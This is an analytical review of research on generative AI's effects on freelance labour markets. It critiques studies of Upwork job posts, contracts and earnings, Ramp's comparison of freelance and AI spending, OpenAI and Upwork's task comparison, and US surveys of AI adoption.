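After ChatGPT's release, substitutable posts fell by 24% relative to unaffected ones (95% interval about 10% to 37%). Unaffected posts grew by 17%, so substitutable posts fell by 11% in absolute terms (1.17 × 0.76 = 0.89). Teutloff and colleagues report a fall of 7% because they add the two percentages instead of multiplying 1.17 by 0.76.

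The fall was largest, and only statistically significant, for jobs that clients expected to last up to three weeks. Posts for writing "about us" pages fell by 59% and posts for blog writing by 20%, while demand for building AI chatbots nearly tripled. Demand for complementary work did not change significantly overall. Freelancers may still have used AI for this work, since a client may post the same job even if AI lets a freelancer finish it in half the time.

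*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the evidence, puts the fall in demand for substitutable skills on freelance platforms at 20–50%. Teutloff and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the review, give the same range in their abstract, so the review isn't independent support for their finding. The upper end applies to niches such as writing property listings, and the average effect was about half as large.

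### From lost posts to lost income

Job posts are only requests for work, so they don't show how much work or income freelancers lost. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) followed about 80,000 people on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared freelancers who offered writing, editing and proofreading with those in occupations that ChatGPT affected less. After ChatGPT's release, the writers' monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%. The release of image generators had almost the same effects on designers.

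Writing posts fell by 30%, but writers appeared to lose only 2% of their jobs. Much of the difference comes from how Hui and colleagues measured jobs. Most freelancers on Upwork get no new job in a typical month, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers used the inverse hyperbolic sine, which resembles a logarithm for large numbers but also works at zero. For very small numbers, it is close to the number itself, so a change of 0.02 can't be interpreted as a 2% fall.

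The paper's other results give a better idea of the size of the decline. A writer's chance of getting any new job in a month fell by 1.2 percentage points, or about 10%, and writers who got work got about 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these imply a fall of roughly 14% in jobs per writer.

Job posts and hires can also change by different amounts. As few as a quarter of the posts that Demirci and colleagues studied led to a hire. Suppose 1,000 posts lead to 250 hires. If posts fall by 21% to 790, but clients now fill 32% of them, there are still about 250 hires. Clients might fill a larger share of posts because each one attracts more bids, or because the posts that disappeared came from people who were never serious about hiring.

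Earnings also depend on the size and price of each job. A study that follows individual freelancers can miss those who did worst. Hui and colleagues collected freelancers' profiles in April 2023, so they missed anyone who had already closed their account.

#### Contracts up to 2026

These early studies cover at most ten months after ChatGPT's release. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, extended the evidence to March 2026 with 2.26 million contracts held by 49,610 Upwork freelancers. They gave each freelancer an exposure score instead of comparing two groups. The score is the share of tasks in the freelancer's line of work that a language model could cut the time for by at least half. Legal translation scored 0.80 and photography 0.02.

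Siddiq and Zhang estimated that contracts fell by 7.0% in the most exposed work relative to unexposed work, and by 9.6% in the last four quarters. These estimates don't directly measure the percentage of contracts lost, because Siddiq and Zhang added one to each quarterly count before taking the logarithm, and 52% of the counts were zero. If everyone in the most exposed work lost the same proportion of their contracts, that proportion would have to be at least about 14% for the whole period and 19% for the last four quarters to produce these estimates.

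| Study | What it counted | Affected work | Compared with | Data end | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demirci and colleagues | Posts | Writing, software, engineering | Data entry, audio, video | July 2023 | −21% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Posts | Graphic design, 3D modelling | Data entry, audio, video | July 2023 | −17% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Posts | Substitutable skills | Unaffected skills | September 2023 | −24% |
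| Hui and colleagues | Jobs per freelancer | Writing | Less affected occupations | April 2023 | −2% as reported, roughly −14% from its components |
| Hui and colleagues | Earnings per freelancer | Writing | Less affected occupations | April 2023 | −5.2% |
| Siddiq and Zhang | Contracts per freelancer | Most exposed work | Unexposed work | March 2026 | −7.0% as reported, at least about −14% if losses were proportional |

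The effect in the study by Siddiq and Zhang grew over time, but surprisingly little given how much AI improved between 2023 and 2026. Part of the explanation may be that AI also affected the comparison group. The exposure scores cover only language models, so audio and music production counts as unexposed even though AI can now generate music. The sample also includes only people who had at least one contract in 2022 and still had a visible profile in 2026. Those who stopped getting work but kept their profiles had no more contracts to lose, and those who closed their accounts are left out. The sample also leaves out freelancers who joined after 2022, so a contract that went to a newcomer looks like a lost one.

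### Competition between freelancers

When job posts decline faster than the number of freelancers, competition for each job increases. Demirci and colleagues found that bids per post rose by 8.6% more in automation-prone work than in the comparison groups. Teutloff and colleagues found that applicants per post rose by about 22% in substitutable work, mainly because there were fewer posts.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, studied job posts and bids from September 2021 to August 2023. Demand fell for the kinds of work that ChatGPT could do, and the supply of freelancers fell by less. Supply held up best in programming, where the average job paid $345, compared with $239 for other work. The researchers conclude that ChatGPT made it easier for freelancers from other fields to take programming jobs. Highly rated freelancers were the most likely to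 move.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that Yiu and colleagues found that freelancers bid on fewer jobs and that some left the platform.

These moves between fields make earnings harder to interpret than job posts. If writers compete for web development jobs, an established web developer can lose income even if clients post as many of those jobs as before. Income can also rise where AI helps freelancers do more work. Teutloff and colleagues cite research by Qiao and colleagues suggesting that AI reduced translators' opportunities and wages but may have increased web developers' earnings.

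Hui and colleagues found no sign that a strong record softened freelancers' losses, and some evidence that top freelancers lost more. Siddiq and Zhang found that after ChatGPT's release, clients hiring for AI-exposed work gave more weight to price and less to experience and reputation, and that work shifted towards cheaper freelancers. Clients may see less reason to pay extra for an expert if they expect everyone to use the same AI tools, but neither study could observe clients' reasons.

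### When freelancers use AI themselves

*From Producing to Validating* (2026) notes that freelancers also use AI to do jobs that clients still post. AI then does some of the work without changing the number of posts. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025 and found that 21 used generative AI in their work. One web developer said ChatGPT wrote 40% of her code.

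Hasan's interviews also show how AI could lower earnings without replacing anyone. Clients can bargain with the possibility of using AI, even if they haven't tried it. When one freelancer asked clients why they were offering less, they replied, "I can do this with AI, too." Another said that his community used to refuse to design a logo for less than $5, but now people charged as little as $1. He mainly blamed inexperienced newcomers, followed by template services (such as Canva) and AI.

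Clients can also use AI for part of a job and hire someone for the rest. A developer told Hasan that clients often built 60–70% of a software project with AI before getting stuck. Such a client still posts one job, perhaps a smaller one that requires a more senior developer. Hasan interviewed mostly students recruited through personal networks and Facebook, so the study can't show how common any of this is, but it does show that the number of posts, prices and AI use can change independently of one another.

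For clients, lost job posts are a better indicator of how many people use AI than lost questions are. The 541,828 clients in Demirci and colleagues' final sample posted only about 2.2 jobs each over two years, so many had too few jobs to divide between freelancers and a chatbot. The number of missing posts may therefore be fairly close to the number of clients who chose AI over a freelancer.

### Other reasons for the falls

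The early studies cover an unusual period for the economy. Zhu, Tyson and Hui (2025) note in *The Invisible Hand* that freelance platforms had a surge of new users and posts during the pandemic. As that boom faded, the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in early 2022 to above 5% by mid-2023, and technology companies laid off many of their staff.

These events make the parallel trends assumption doubtful, particularly for software, since start-ups that can no longer borrow cheaply are likely to cut development and marketing before routine data entry. Companies that lay off staff may also cancel freelance projects, or they may hire freelancers to do the work of the people they dismissed.

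Some of the detailed results are hard to explain with the economy alone. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand fell more for translating Western European languages than for Arabic and Hebrew, which language models handled less well. Higher interest rates wouldn't obviously cause that difference. But the researchers warn that estimates for individual clusters are unreliable, because with so many clusters some large differences will appear by chance.

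Because image generators arrived before ChatGPT, their results also make a general downturn a less likely explanation for the fall in job posts. When Demirci and colleagues excluded data from after ChatGPT's release, posts for image work had already fallen by 13% relative to the comparison groups. An alternative method gave a smaller fall that wasn't statistically significant. Interest rates were also rising in those months, so the earlier date doesn't rule out a downturn.

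#### Changes made by the platforms

A platform can change the number of posts by changing its fees, advertising or search results. A new minimum fee, for example, would lead clients to post fewer very small jobs, which might reduce writing posts more than software posts. Teutloff and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such changes. They point out that monthly traffic to the platform stayed roughly constant around ChatGPT's release, but that wouldn't reveal a change that affected only some types of work. Outsiders can't check the platform's announcements for such changes because the platform is anonymous.

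Platforms also rename skills, so an analyst who only counts posts with a particular tag could mistake a new label for a drop in demand. Teutloff and colleagues noticed that some clusters suddenly vanished while similar ones surged, and they merged those clusters to avoid this error.

#### Work that leaves the platform

A client who finds a good copywriter on a platform can hire her directly the next time, which lowers the number of posts even if neither of them uses AI. Direct hiring would bias the estimates only if it grew more for writing than for the comparison work after November 2022. Hui and colleagues couldn't observe work outside Upwork, but they cite research from 2017 suggesting that freelancers rarely use several platforms and that clients don't readily switch between online and offline hiring.

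Clients may also bring work in-house because of AI. Teutloff and colleagues found that posts seeking novices fell by about 15% in complementary work, relative to unaffected work. They suggest that AI helped junior employees do tasks their companies used to send to novice freelancers. If so, the drop in posts reflects AI use, but employees still do the work.

### Posts that ask for AI skills

AI also creates freelance work, which can hide some of the losses in a platform's total. Zhu and colleagues collected 1.83 million posts on Freelancer.com from January 2022 to April 2024 and searched them for generative AI skills and keywords. Matching posts rose from about 15 a day before ChatGPT's release to 29 a day afterwards. About half of the posts involving ChatGPT were for building it into software, and about a quarter were for content of the kind people used to write.

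Zhu and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's release increased AI-related posts by 750 a day, which can't be right because there were only 29 such posts a day in total. They compared changes in the number of posts rather than percentage changes. AI-related posts rose by about 14 a day while all other posts fell by about 736 a day, and the method treated the difference between these changes as ChatGPT's effect. This assumes that, without ChatGPT, AI-related posts would also have fallen by 736 a day, from a starting level of 15.

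The comparison group's totals imply that posts on Freelancer.com fell from about 2,620 a day before ChatGPT's release to 1,890 afterwards, a 28% drop. New AI-related posts offset only about 2% of that drop. But this is a simple before-and-after comparison, so it also includes the effects of the end of the pandemic boom and every other change in the market.

AI-related posts tend to be for larger jobs. On Freelancer.com, their median minimum budget was 42% higher than that of other posts. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) reports that their fixed-price budgets on Upwork were about 52% higher, after adjusting for the type of work and the month. Counting posts therefore understates how much AI-related work adds to spending.

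### Upwork's results in 2026

Upwork's own figures show a similar shift towards larger jobs. In the third quarter of 2026, Upwork (2026) reported $914 million in gross services volume, roughly what clients spend through the platform. Spending rose 8% per active client and 9% per contract from a year earlier. Work by freelancers with AI skills grew 55% to $112 million, or 12% of the total. Some of that growth may come from existing freelancers adding AI to their lists of skills.

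Upwork is doing less well than those growth rates suggest. Second-quarter revenue fell 1.7% from a year earlier, and the company cut its full-year revenue forecast from $775 million to $740 million, according to StockStory's *5 Insightful Analyst Questions From Upwork’s Q2 Earnings Call* (2026). Management said the number of active clients had fallen because AI was automating simpler work and changes in Google Search were bringing in fewer customers.

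As with Chegg, only part of the loss is evidence that customers chose AI. A business that never finds Upwork through Google might still hire a freelancer elsewhere. Upwork hasn't published figures that separate the two causes.

Average spending per client can rise when small clients leave, even if the remaining clients spend no more than before. If nine clients spend $1,000 a year each and a tenth spends $41,000, the average is $5,000. If four of the small clients switch to chatbots, the average rises to about $7,700, although the platform has lost $4,000 in annual spending. Upwork attributes the rise in its own spending per client to greater use by existing clients and a move towards higher-value work. The 7% growth in contracts worth at least $100,000 supports that explanation, but the loss of small clients would also raise the average.

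## Freelance demand compared with records of AI use and spending

Freelance platforms have no record of what clients do elsewhere, so studies that rely only on their data can't show whether a client who stops posting jobs is using a chatbot for the work instead. Two studies from 2026 also use data on AI. One compares what companies pay freelance platforms with what they pay AI developers, and the other compares the jobs clients post on Upwork with the tasks people bring to ChatGPT.

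### Payments to freelancers and AI developers

Ramp provides businesses with corporate cards and bill-payment software, so it has records of their spending. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026), who works for Ramp, used these records to follow companies from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025, adding up their payments to seven freelance marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, and to two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. The sample includes only companies that paid a marketplace in both of the first two quarters of 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

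The marketplaces' share of these companies' spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. The share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

Even if every dollar withdrawn from freelancers went to AI, that would account for only 18% of the increase in AI's share. The rest of the increase went to things these companies hadn't been buying on freelance marketplaces. Some of the companies were presumably building AI models into their own products.

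The freelance share would also have fallen if the companies had spent more on other things, so Stevens checked total marketplace spending in dollars. It began shrinking only around the third quarter of 2024, nearly two years after ChatGPT's release. Most of the earlier fall in share probably came from growth in other spending.

The sample excludes companies that first hired a freelancer after early 2022. Some original buyers will always leave, so without newcomers the group's spending can shrink even in a steady market. Upwork (2025) reported that clients across its whole platform spent $1,018 million in the third quarter of 2025, when Stevens's data end. That was 1.9% more than a year earlier, although the number of active clients had fallen by 7%.

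Spending on Upwork has fallen since then. Upwork (2026) reported $966 million for the second quarter of 2026, down 3.6% from a year earlier. Upwork reported $914 million for the third quarter, down 10%. Ramp's figures could be an early sign of this decline, but they greatly overstate how far the whole market had fallen by 2025.

### How Stevens arrived at three cents

To estimate how much AI spending replaced each dollar of freelance spending, Stevens sorted the companies into four groups by the share of their money that went to freelance marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022. Stevens calls this share the company's exposure to AI, assuming that a company that spends heavily on freelancers has more to gain from trying AI.

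The paper calls the four groups quartiles, which normally means quarters of the sample, but it also describes the top group as companies that spent at least 75% of their money on marketplaces. The usual meaning fits the results better. More than half of the companies spent nothing on marketplaces three years later, so if the second-highest group had been spending 50–75% of its money there, its share should have fallen by far more than the two percentage points Stevens found.

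Stevens then fitted the following equation twice, once for the share of spending that went to marketplaces and once for the share that went to AI developers:

**share of spending by company *i* in quarter *t* = α*ᵢ* + γ*ₜ* + δ*ₜ* × exposure*ᵢ* + ε*ᵢₜ***

As in the equation for Stack Overflow, the first two terms allow for each company's usual share and for changes that affected all the companies in the same quarter. The equation is a difference-in-differences with several levels of exposure, and δ*ₜ* measures how much further the share had moved since early 2022 in a more exposed group than in the least exposed one.

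The table shows the results for the third quarter of 2025. The paper doesn't state the AI increase for the second-highest group, so the table uses the figure implied by the other two numbers.

| Exposure group | Marketplaces' share of spending | AI developers' share of spending | Extra AI spending per $1 less on freelancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | −15 points | +0.8 points | $0.03 |
| Second highest | −2 points | about +0.6 points | $0.30 |

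Stevens calculated the last column by dividing the change in AI spending by the change in marketplace spending. For the highest group, 0.8 divided by 15 is about $0.05, not the listed $0.03. The paper also describes the result as a 20- to 25-fold cost saving, which corresponds to $0.04 or $0.05, whereas $0.03 would be a 33-fold saving. Rounding can't account for the difference, and the paper doesn't explain it.

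The tenfold difference between the two groups' ratios comes almost entirely from freelance spending. The highest group cut its freelance share more than seven times as much as the next group, but raised its AI share only about a third more. If AI were replacing the lost freelance work, we might expect companies that cut more to buy much more AI. Stevens suggests that heavy users of freelancers may benefit from economies of scale, which is possible because a chatbot subscription costs the same whether it replaces one blog post or fifty. But we would see the same pattern if much of the fall in freelance spending were unrelated to AI.

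### Companies chosen when their spending was high

One reason to expect such a fall is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of anything chosen for an unusually high value to be closer to average when measured again. Freelance spending is especially prone to this because companies often hire freelancers for a single project, such as a new website.

Suppose there are 400 identical companies. In any quarter, 100 of them have a project and spend 20% of their money on freelancers, while the other 300 spend nothing on them. An analyst picks the 100 companies with a project in spring 2022 and looks at them again three years later. Only 25 happen to have a project then, so the group's average share has fallen from 20% to 5%. This 15-point fall is the same as in Stevens's highest group, although AI played no part and the 400 companies together spend as much on freelancers as before.

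In the example, 75 of the 100 chosen companies also appear to have given up freelancers. Stevens found that more than half of the businesses that used freelancers in 2022 spent nothing on them in the second quarter of 2025. Ramp's public summary of the study, *AI's first substitution*, emphasises that these businesses "have stopped entirely", but some may have hired a freelancer in the quarter before or after.

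Neither the paper nor the summary gives the rate at which companies stopped using freelancers before ChatGPT. If a fifth of the remaining buyers left each year for ordinary reasons, 49% would be gone after three years. Ramp could estimate the ordinary rate by counting how many of the companies that hired freelancers in the third quarter of 2021 were still doing so a year later, before ChatGPT's release.

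Comparing with the least exposed group doesn't remove this bias and may increase it. If companies are chosen for unusually low freelance spending, that spending tends to rise back towards their average, which widens the gap between the groups.

Some evidence goes against the simplest version of this explanation, in which spring 2022 was an isolated peak and the most exposed companies spent a smaller share on freelancers a few months earlier. Stevens found that they spent significantly more in the last quarter of 2021, and describes this as a possible problem with the assumption of parallel trends. It suggests that their freelance spending was already falling. They may have been young companies that started with freelancers and later hired staff. Stevens points out that the later fall was much larger and lasted longer, but a company that replaces freelancers with staff would also show a large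 and lasting fall.

The timing raises a similar doubt. Stevens dates ChatGPT's release to October 2022, although OpenAI released it on 30 November, and the post-AI period in the equation starts in July 2022. Stevens reports a significant result for the most exposed group in every period. If that includes the quarter from July to September, the companies were already moving away from freelancers before ChatGPT was released.

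### Why three cents is not a cost saving

Ramp presents the $0.03 as "roughly 25x cost savings" and says companies are keeping or reinvesting the difference. To measure a saving, we would need to know what the same work cost with freelancers and with AI. Stevens's ratio compares two changes in spending and doesn't account for what work the companies got done.

Any fall in freelance spending that AI didn't cause makes AI look cheaper than it is. If regression to the mean and company growth explained 10 points of the 15-point fall, the remaining 5 points would mean that companies spent $0.16 on AI for each dollar of freelance spending it replaced, three times the $0.05 calculated from the published changes.

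The ratio also leaves out several costs of using AI. Stevens excluded Google, Meta and Microsoft because their AI products were too hard to separate from everything else they sell. Payments to smaller companies that resell AI inside their own software are missing too. The largest omission may be the time employees spend writing prompts and correcting the results. Suppose $30 of AI replaces a $1,000 freelance job, but an employee who costs $50 an hour spends six hours on it. The total cost is $330, so the company has saved 67% rather than 97%. If the company hired someone to do the work instead, it may have saved nothing.

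Other errors could make the ratio too high. The most exposed companies may have bought some of their extra AI for purposes unrelated to freelancing. A marketing agency, for example, probably spends a larger share of its money on both freelancers and AI than a restaurant does, because it doesn't have to buy food. That would also help explain why Stevens found that companies with higher freelance shares before ChatGPT had higher AI shares afterwards.

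There is a more basic problem with calling the ratio an amount per dollar. Stevens compared average shares of spending, and a percentage point is worth far more at a large company than at a small one. Consider a group of two companies:

| | Total spending per quarter | Change in freelance share | Change in AI share | Change in freelance spending | Change in AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
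| Large company | $1,000,000 | 0 points | +1 point | $0 | +$10,000 |
| Small company | $10,000 | −30 points | 0 points | −$3,000 | $0 |
| Average of the shares, total of the dollars | | −15 points | +0.5 points | −$3,000 | +$10,000 |

The ratio of the average shares is 0.5 to 15, or $0.03 of AI spending for every dollar withdrawn from freelancers. In actual dollars, the group spent $3.33 more on AI for every dollar it withdrew. No company replaced freelancers with AI, because the company that bought AI was not the one that stopped hiring freelancers.

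The example is extreme, but the most exposed companies in Stevens's sample must have been unusually small spenders, because their freelance share fell by 15 points more than the least exposed group's, while marketplaces accounted for only 0.66% of the whole sample's spending at the start. Ramp has each company's AI and freelance spending, so it could check whether companies that bought AI cut their freelance spending more than similar companies that didn't, but Stevens reports only the separate changes for each group.

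Stevens acknowledges that some costs are missing, puts the true ratio between $0.03 and $0.30, and warns that the results don't show what will happen to overall employment. Ramp repeats the range and the warning in its summary, but still concludes that AI is "an order of magnitude cheaper". Ramp sells software for managing company spending, so it benefits from publicity about the large savings its data can reveal.

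Marketplaces also cover only part of freelancing. A commenter on the newsletter version, *AI's First Substitution*, said that most companies they knew had been hiring more contractors directly. They suggested comparing the results with the number of 1099 forms, which American businesses file for payments to contractors. That would be a good test. In a survey of 2,400 American knowledge workers, Upwork (2026) found that the share who freelanced had risen from 28% to 38% in a year. Upwork has an interest in showing growth in freelancing, and such a large rise in one year is hard to believe, but freelancing could grow while these companies spend less on marketplaces.

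### Comparing ChatGPT use with Upwork posts

Payment records show that a company bought AI, but not what it used AI for. By contrast, Chin and colleagues, who work for OpenAI and Upwork, could see which tasks people brought to ChatGPT and which jobs clients posted on Upwork, but they didn't link the ChatGPT users to the Upwork clients.

They took 36,896 conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts between January 2025 and June 2026 and had an OpenAI model assign each one to one of Upwork's work categories, such as content writing or mobile development. They left out schoolwork but kept other personal conversations.

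The ChatGPT conversations and the Upwork posts covered very different mixes of work. Content writing made up 14.5% of the ChatGPT conversations but 1.3% of Upwork posts in the first half of 2026. Video and animation made up about 1% of the conversations and 10% of the posts.

For each of 63 categories, Chin and colleagues then calculated how heavily people used ChatGPT for it relative to its earlier importance on Upwork:

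**ChatGPT intensity = share of ChatGPT conversations in late 2025 ÷ share of Upwork posts in early 2023**

An intensity above 1 means that the category was more prominent in ChatGPT than it had been on Upwork. Content writing had an intensity of about 3. The researchers compared each category's intensity with the change in its share of Upwork posts between early 2023 and late 2025.

If people were using ChatGPT instead of hiring freelancers, high-intensity categories should have lost share and low-intensity ones should have gained it. This was true of 43 of the 63 categories (68%). Of the other 20, six gained share despite high intensity and 14 lost share despite low intensity.

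This comparison is a useful check on the marketplace studies, which had to infer AI use from the jobs that disappeared. Guessing from the Upwork data alone that people relied heavily on ChatGPT in every category that lost share would have been right about two thirds of the time, compared with roughly half for random guessing. The 43 matches are unlikely to be luck, although the categories aren't independent, because one can gain share only if others lose it.

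#### Which way noise would bias the result

The formulas for a category's intensity and its change in share both use its Upwork share in early 2023, so an unusual value in those six months distorts both numbers and could produce a false pattern.

Suppose a category always accounts for 2% of ChatGPT conversations and normally for 2% of Upwork posts. Its true intensity is 1, and its normal share of posts isn't changing. The table shows what happens if its share of posts in early 2023 was temporarily above or below 2%.

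| Upwork share in early 2023 | Calculated intensity | Apparent change in Upwork share |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (too high) | 0.8 | −20% |
| 2.0% (normal) | 1.0 | 0% |
| 1.6% (too low) | 1.25 | +25% |

In the first row, the category seems to have lost share despite low intensity, and in the last, it seems to have gained share despite high intensity. Both would count as exceptions to the pattern that Chin and colleagues found. This kind of noise may have produced some of the 20 exceptions, so the true relationship may be stronger than it looks.

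Besides noise, changes in demand unrelated to ChatGPT could affect the results. For example, clients may want more videos because social media sites favour them, which would raise the share of a low-intensity category. Chin and colleagues don't report trends from before 2023, so we can't tell which categories were already growing or shrinking. They call their results descriptive and don't claim that ChatGPT caused the changes.

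The 2023 baseline also comes after ChatGPT's release. If posts for writing jobs fell as quickly on Upwork as on the platform Demirci and colleagues studied, the baseline already reflects part of the loss, and the later change understates ChatGPT's effect on demand for writing.

#### AI use that the comparison misses

The sample includes only consumer ChatGPT accounts, so it leaves out business accounts, tools from other companies and software that calls an AI model directly. Many businesses use AI in these ways, and businesses are the clients most likely to replace a freelancer.

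Web development lost more share than any other category between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, about 2 percentage points. This is surprising because it made up only 0.46% of ChatGPT conversations, which suggests low exposure to AI by the intensity measure. But people who build websites with AI often use specialised coding agents, so AI could have replaced much of this work without the change appearing in consumer chats. Alternatively, similar jobs may have been relabelled as mobile development, which gained 2.3 points over the same period.

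Shares of posts also don't show whether the total rose or fell. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports third-party counts in which Upwork posts fell by 19.1% in the first half of 2026. Chin and colleagues found that video and animation rose from 8.6% to 10.0% of posts over the year to the first half of 2026. If the 19.1% covers the same year, the number of video and animation posts fell by about 6%, even though the category's gain in share was among the largest. A gain in share is therefore poor evidence that demand for human work is growing.

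The number of posts can fall much faster than spending. Upwork reported that clients spent only 1.9% less in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Spending falls more slowly partly because clients keep paying for contracts that began with older posts. Another reason seems to be that small jobs disappeared fastest. In the counts that Huxiu cites, entry-level posts fell by 29.3%, and Upwork's management said in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less.

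### Larger projects that involve AI

People can use AI and still hire freelancers, and AI may make some freelancers more useful. Economists call two things *complements* when having more of one makes people want more of the other. Chin and colleagues looked for signs that AI and freelancers are complements in posts that ask for AI skills, require AI tools or involve improving AI-generated work.

AI-related projects had larger fixed-price budgets, and those paid by the hour also involved more work. Freelancers on them worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days than those on other hourly contracts in the same category and month. The hourly rates that clients offered were only about 1.5% higher.

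AI-related posts also combined tasks in less familiar ways. On average, 8.4% of their task pairs had rarely appeared together before generative AI, compared with 2.4% in other posts. A client might ask for AI-generated clips with conventional editing and motion graphics. Chin and colleagues suggest that cheaper experimentation leads clients to try more versions and take on more ambitious projects.

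This is reasonable evidence that AI creates demand for some human work, but it doesn't show that AI made any particular project larger. Adding a chatbot to a company's software may be a bigger job than fixing a web page. Substitution could also explain part of the pattern. A client who wants a single AI-generated image can make it without hiring anyone, so the AI-related jobs that reach Upwork will tend to be the larger ones. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare the same client's spending before and after it started using AI.

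More recent figures suggest that AI contracts are becoming more common but typically smaller. According to Huxiu, the number of Upwork contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in the year to early 2026, but average income per contract fell by 13%. Total income from these contracts would still have risen by about 65%. Upwork reported that spending on AI-related work of all kinds grew by 22% in the second quarter of 2026, while total spending on the platform fell.

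### Who paid for the research

The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, and both companies benefit from the idea that AI and freelancers work well together. OpenAI sells a product that many people fear will take their jobs, and Upwork has to persuade freelancers and investors that people will still be worth hiring. The companies also do business with each other. Upwork uses OpenAI's models to detect fraudulent job posts, and in April 2026 it launched an app inside ChatGPT that helps users find freelancers.

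The companies' interests don't make the results wrong, and the report states that content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. Those interests are easier to see in what the companies chose to emphasise. The one-sentence description of *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI's page announcing the report, mentions "shifting demand", new combinations of skills, larger budgets and more hours, but no decline. Outsiders can't repeat the analysis with other definitions because neither company has published the underlying data. Ramp hasn't published its payment records either.

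### What matched data would add

Ramp's records show how much each company spends on AI and on freelancers, but not which tasks either one does. OpenAI and Upwork have data on the tasks but haven't matched ChatGPT users to freelance clients. Researchers could test much more directly whether AI replaces freelancers if they had records that followed the same companies across all three sources.

Researchers could take companies that hired freelancers to write blog posts, for example, and compare those that started using AI for writing in March with similar ones that started in September. If AI replaced freelancers, the first group should cut its freelance writing jobs from March, while its spending on work that AI can't do should stay about the same. The browsing-panel studies used this method to estimate the effect of chatbots on searching. It would also reduce the problem of regression to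 the mean, as long as the researchers didn't choose companies for unusually high freelance spending in a single quarter.

Companies might still adopt AI when they decide to cut costs, and would have dropped some freelancers anyway. Upwork could avoid this problem by offering a free AI subscription to randomly chosen clients and comparing their later spending with that of other clients. To estimate how much clients saved, researchers would also have to record how much time employees spent on the work and whether it was as good as the freelancers' work.

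Upwork's app inside ChatGPT may already produce some matched records, since it connects people planning a project with AI to freelancers they might hire. But people who open the app are already considering hiring someone, and those who finish the job with ChatGPT alone have no reason to use it. An analyst who relied on the app's records would therefore see cases where AI led to freelance work and miss most of the cases where AI replaced it.

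## Surveys and usage records

The most direct ways to measure AI adoption are to ask people whether they use it and to count its use in the records of companies that sell or buy it. Neither method requires an estimate of what would have happened without AI, but the results vary widely. In December 2026, Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reported that about a quarter of American businesses used AI, according to the Census Bureau. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 53% of employees told Gallup they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. Among people who answered Stack Overflow's 2026 developer survey, 83% used AI. These figures can all be accurate because the surveys asked different people different questions.

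### The same workers over different periods

The Census Bureau runs a survey of businesses and a household survey that covers AI at work, the latter described in its *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) publish a quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, from their own survey of working-age adults. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta surveys executives, and Allen (2026) compares its results with those of the other surveys in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.

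| Survey | Who answers | What counts as use | Date | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, businesses | Businesses | Any business function, last two weeks | Reported December 2026 | about 25% |
| Atlanta Fed | Executives | Share of employees whose firm uses AI | November 2025 | 78% |
| Gallup | Employees | At least a few times a year | Third quarter of 2026 | 53% |
| Gallup | Employees | Daily | Third quarter of 2026 | 16% |
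| Bick and colleagues | Workers | Uses generative AI for their job | Second quarter of 2026 | 45% |
| Bick and colleagues | Workers | In the last week | Second quarter of 2026 | 39% |
| Census, households | Workers | Ever, for any of 11 tasks | March 2026 | 55% |

The results of the three worker surveys are closer than the table suggests. In the Census household survey, 70% of people who had ever used AI at work had used it in the last week and 24% had used it every day, which is 39% and 13% of all workers. The 39% matches the figure from Bick and colleagues, and the 13% is close to Gallup's 16%, which is half a year more recent. The Census Bureau defined AI more broadly, with voice recognition as one example, but that seems to have made little difference.

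The rate of use "at least a few times a year" is a poor measure of how often people use AI. Daily use has doubled in little more than a year, from 8% of workers in a mid-2025 Gallup survey that Allen cites. Gallup's overall rate rose only from 50% in February 2026, the figure in Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026), to 53% in the third quarter, so an analyst who followed only that rate would think AI use had almost stopped growing.

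Small changes between quarters may also be sampling noise. In the series from Bick and colleagues, adoption fell from 33.3% to 31.0% in late 2024 and then rose steadily. Some workers may have stopped using AI for a few months, but a simpler explanation is that the survey reached different people.

### Counting firms or counting workers

A survey of businesses usually counts a bakery with four employees and a bank with 40,000 as one business each. Because large firms are more likely to use AI, the share of firms that use it is lower than the share of workers whose employers use it. The table shows a hypothetical economy of 100 firms.

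| | Firms | Employees | Firms using AI | Employees at those firms | Employees who use AI themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms (10 employees each) | 90 | 900 | 18 | 180 | 90 |
| Large firms (210 employees each) | 10 | 2,100 | 6 | 1,260 | 420 |
| All | 100 | 3,000 | 24 (24%) | 1,440 (48%) | 510 (17%) |

The adoption rate in this economy depends on how it is measured. The *firm-weighted* rate, which counts every firm equally, is 24%. The *employment-weighted* rate, which counts each firm in proportion to its staff, is 48%. A survey of workers would find a rate of 17% if nobody used AI at the other 76 firms.

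According to Allen, 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers. The 0.9% of firms with at least 250 employees employ 56% of workers. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 37% of these large firms used AI in the first half of 2026, compared with 17% to 20% of all firms.

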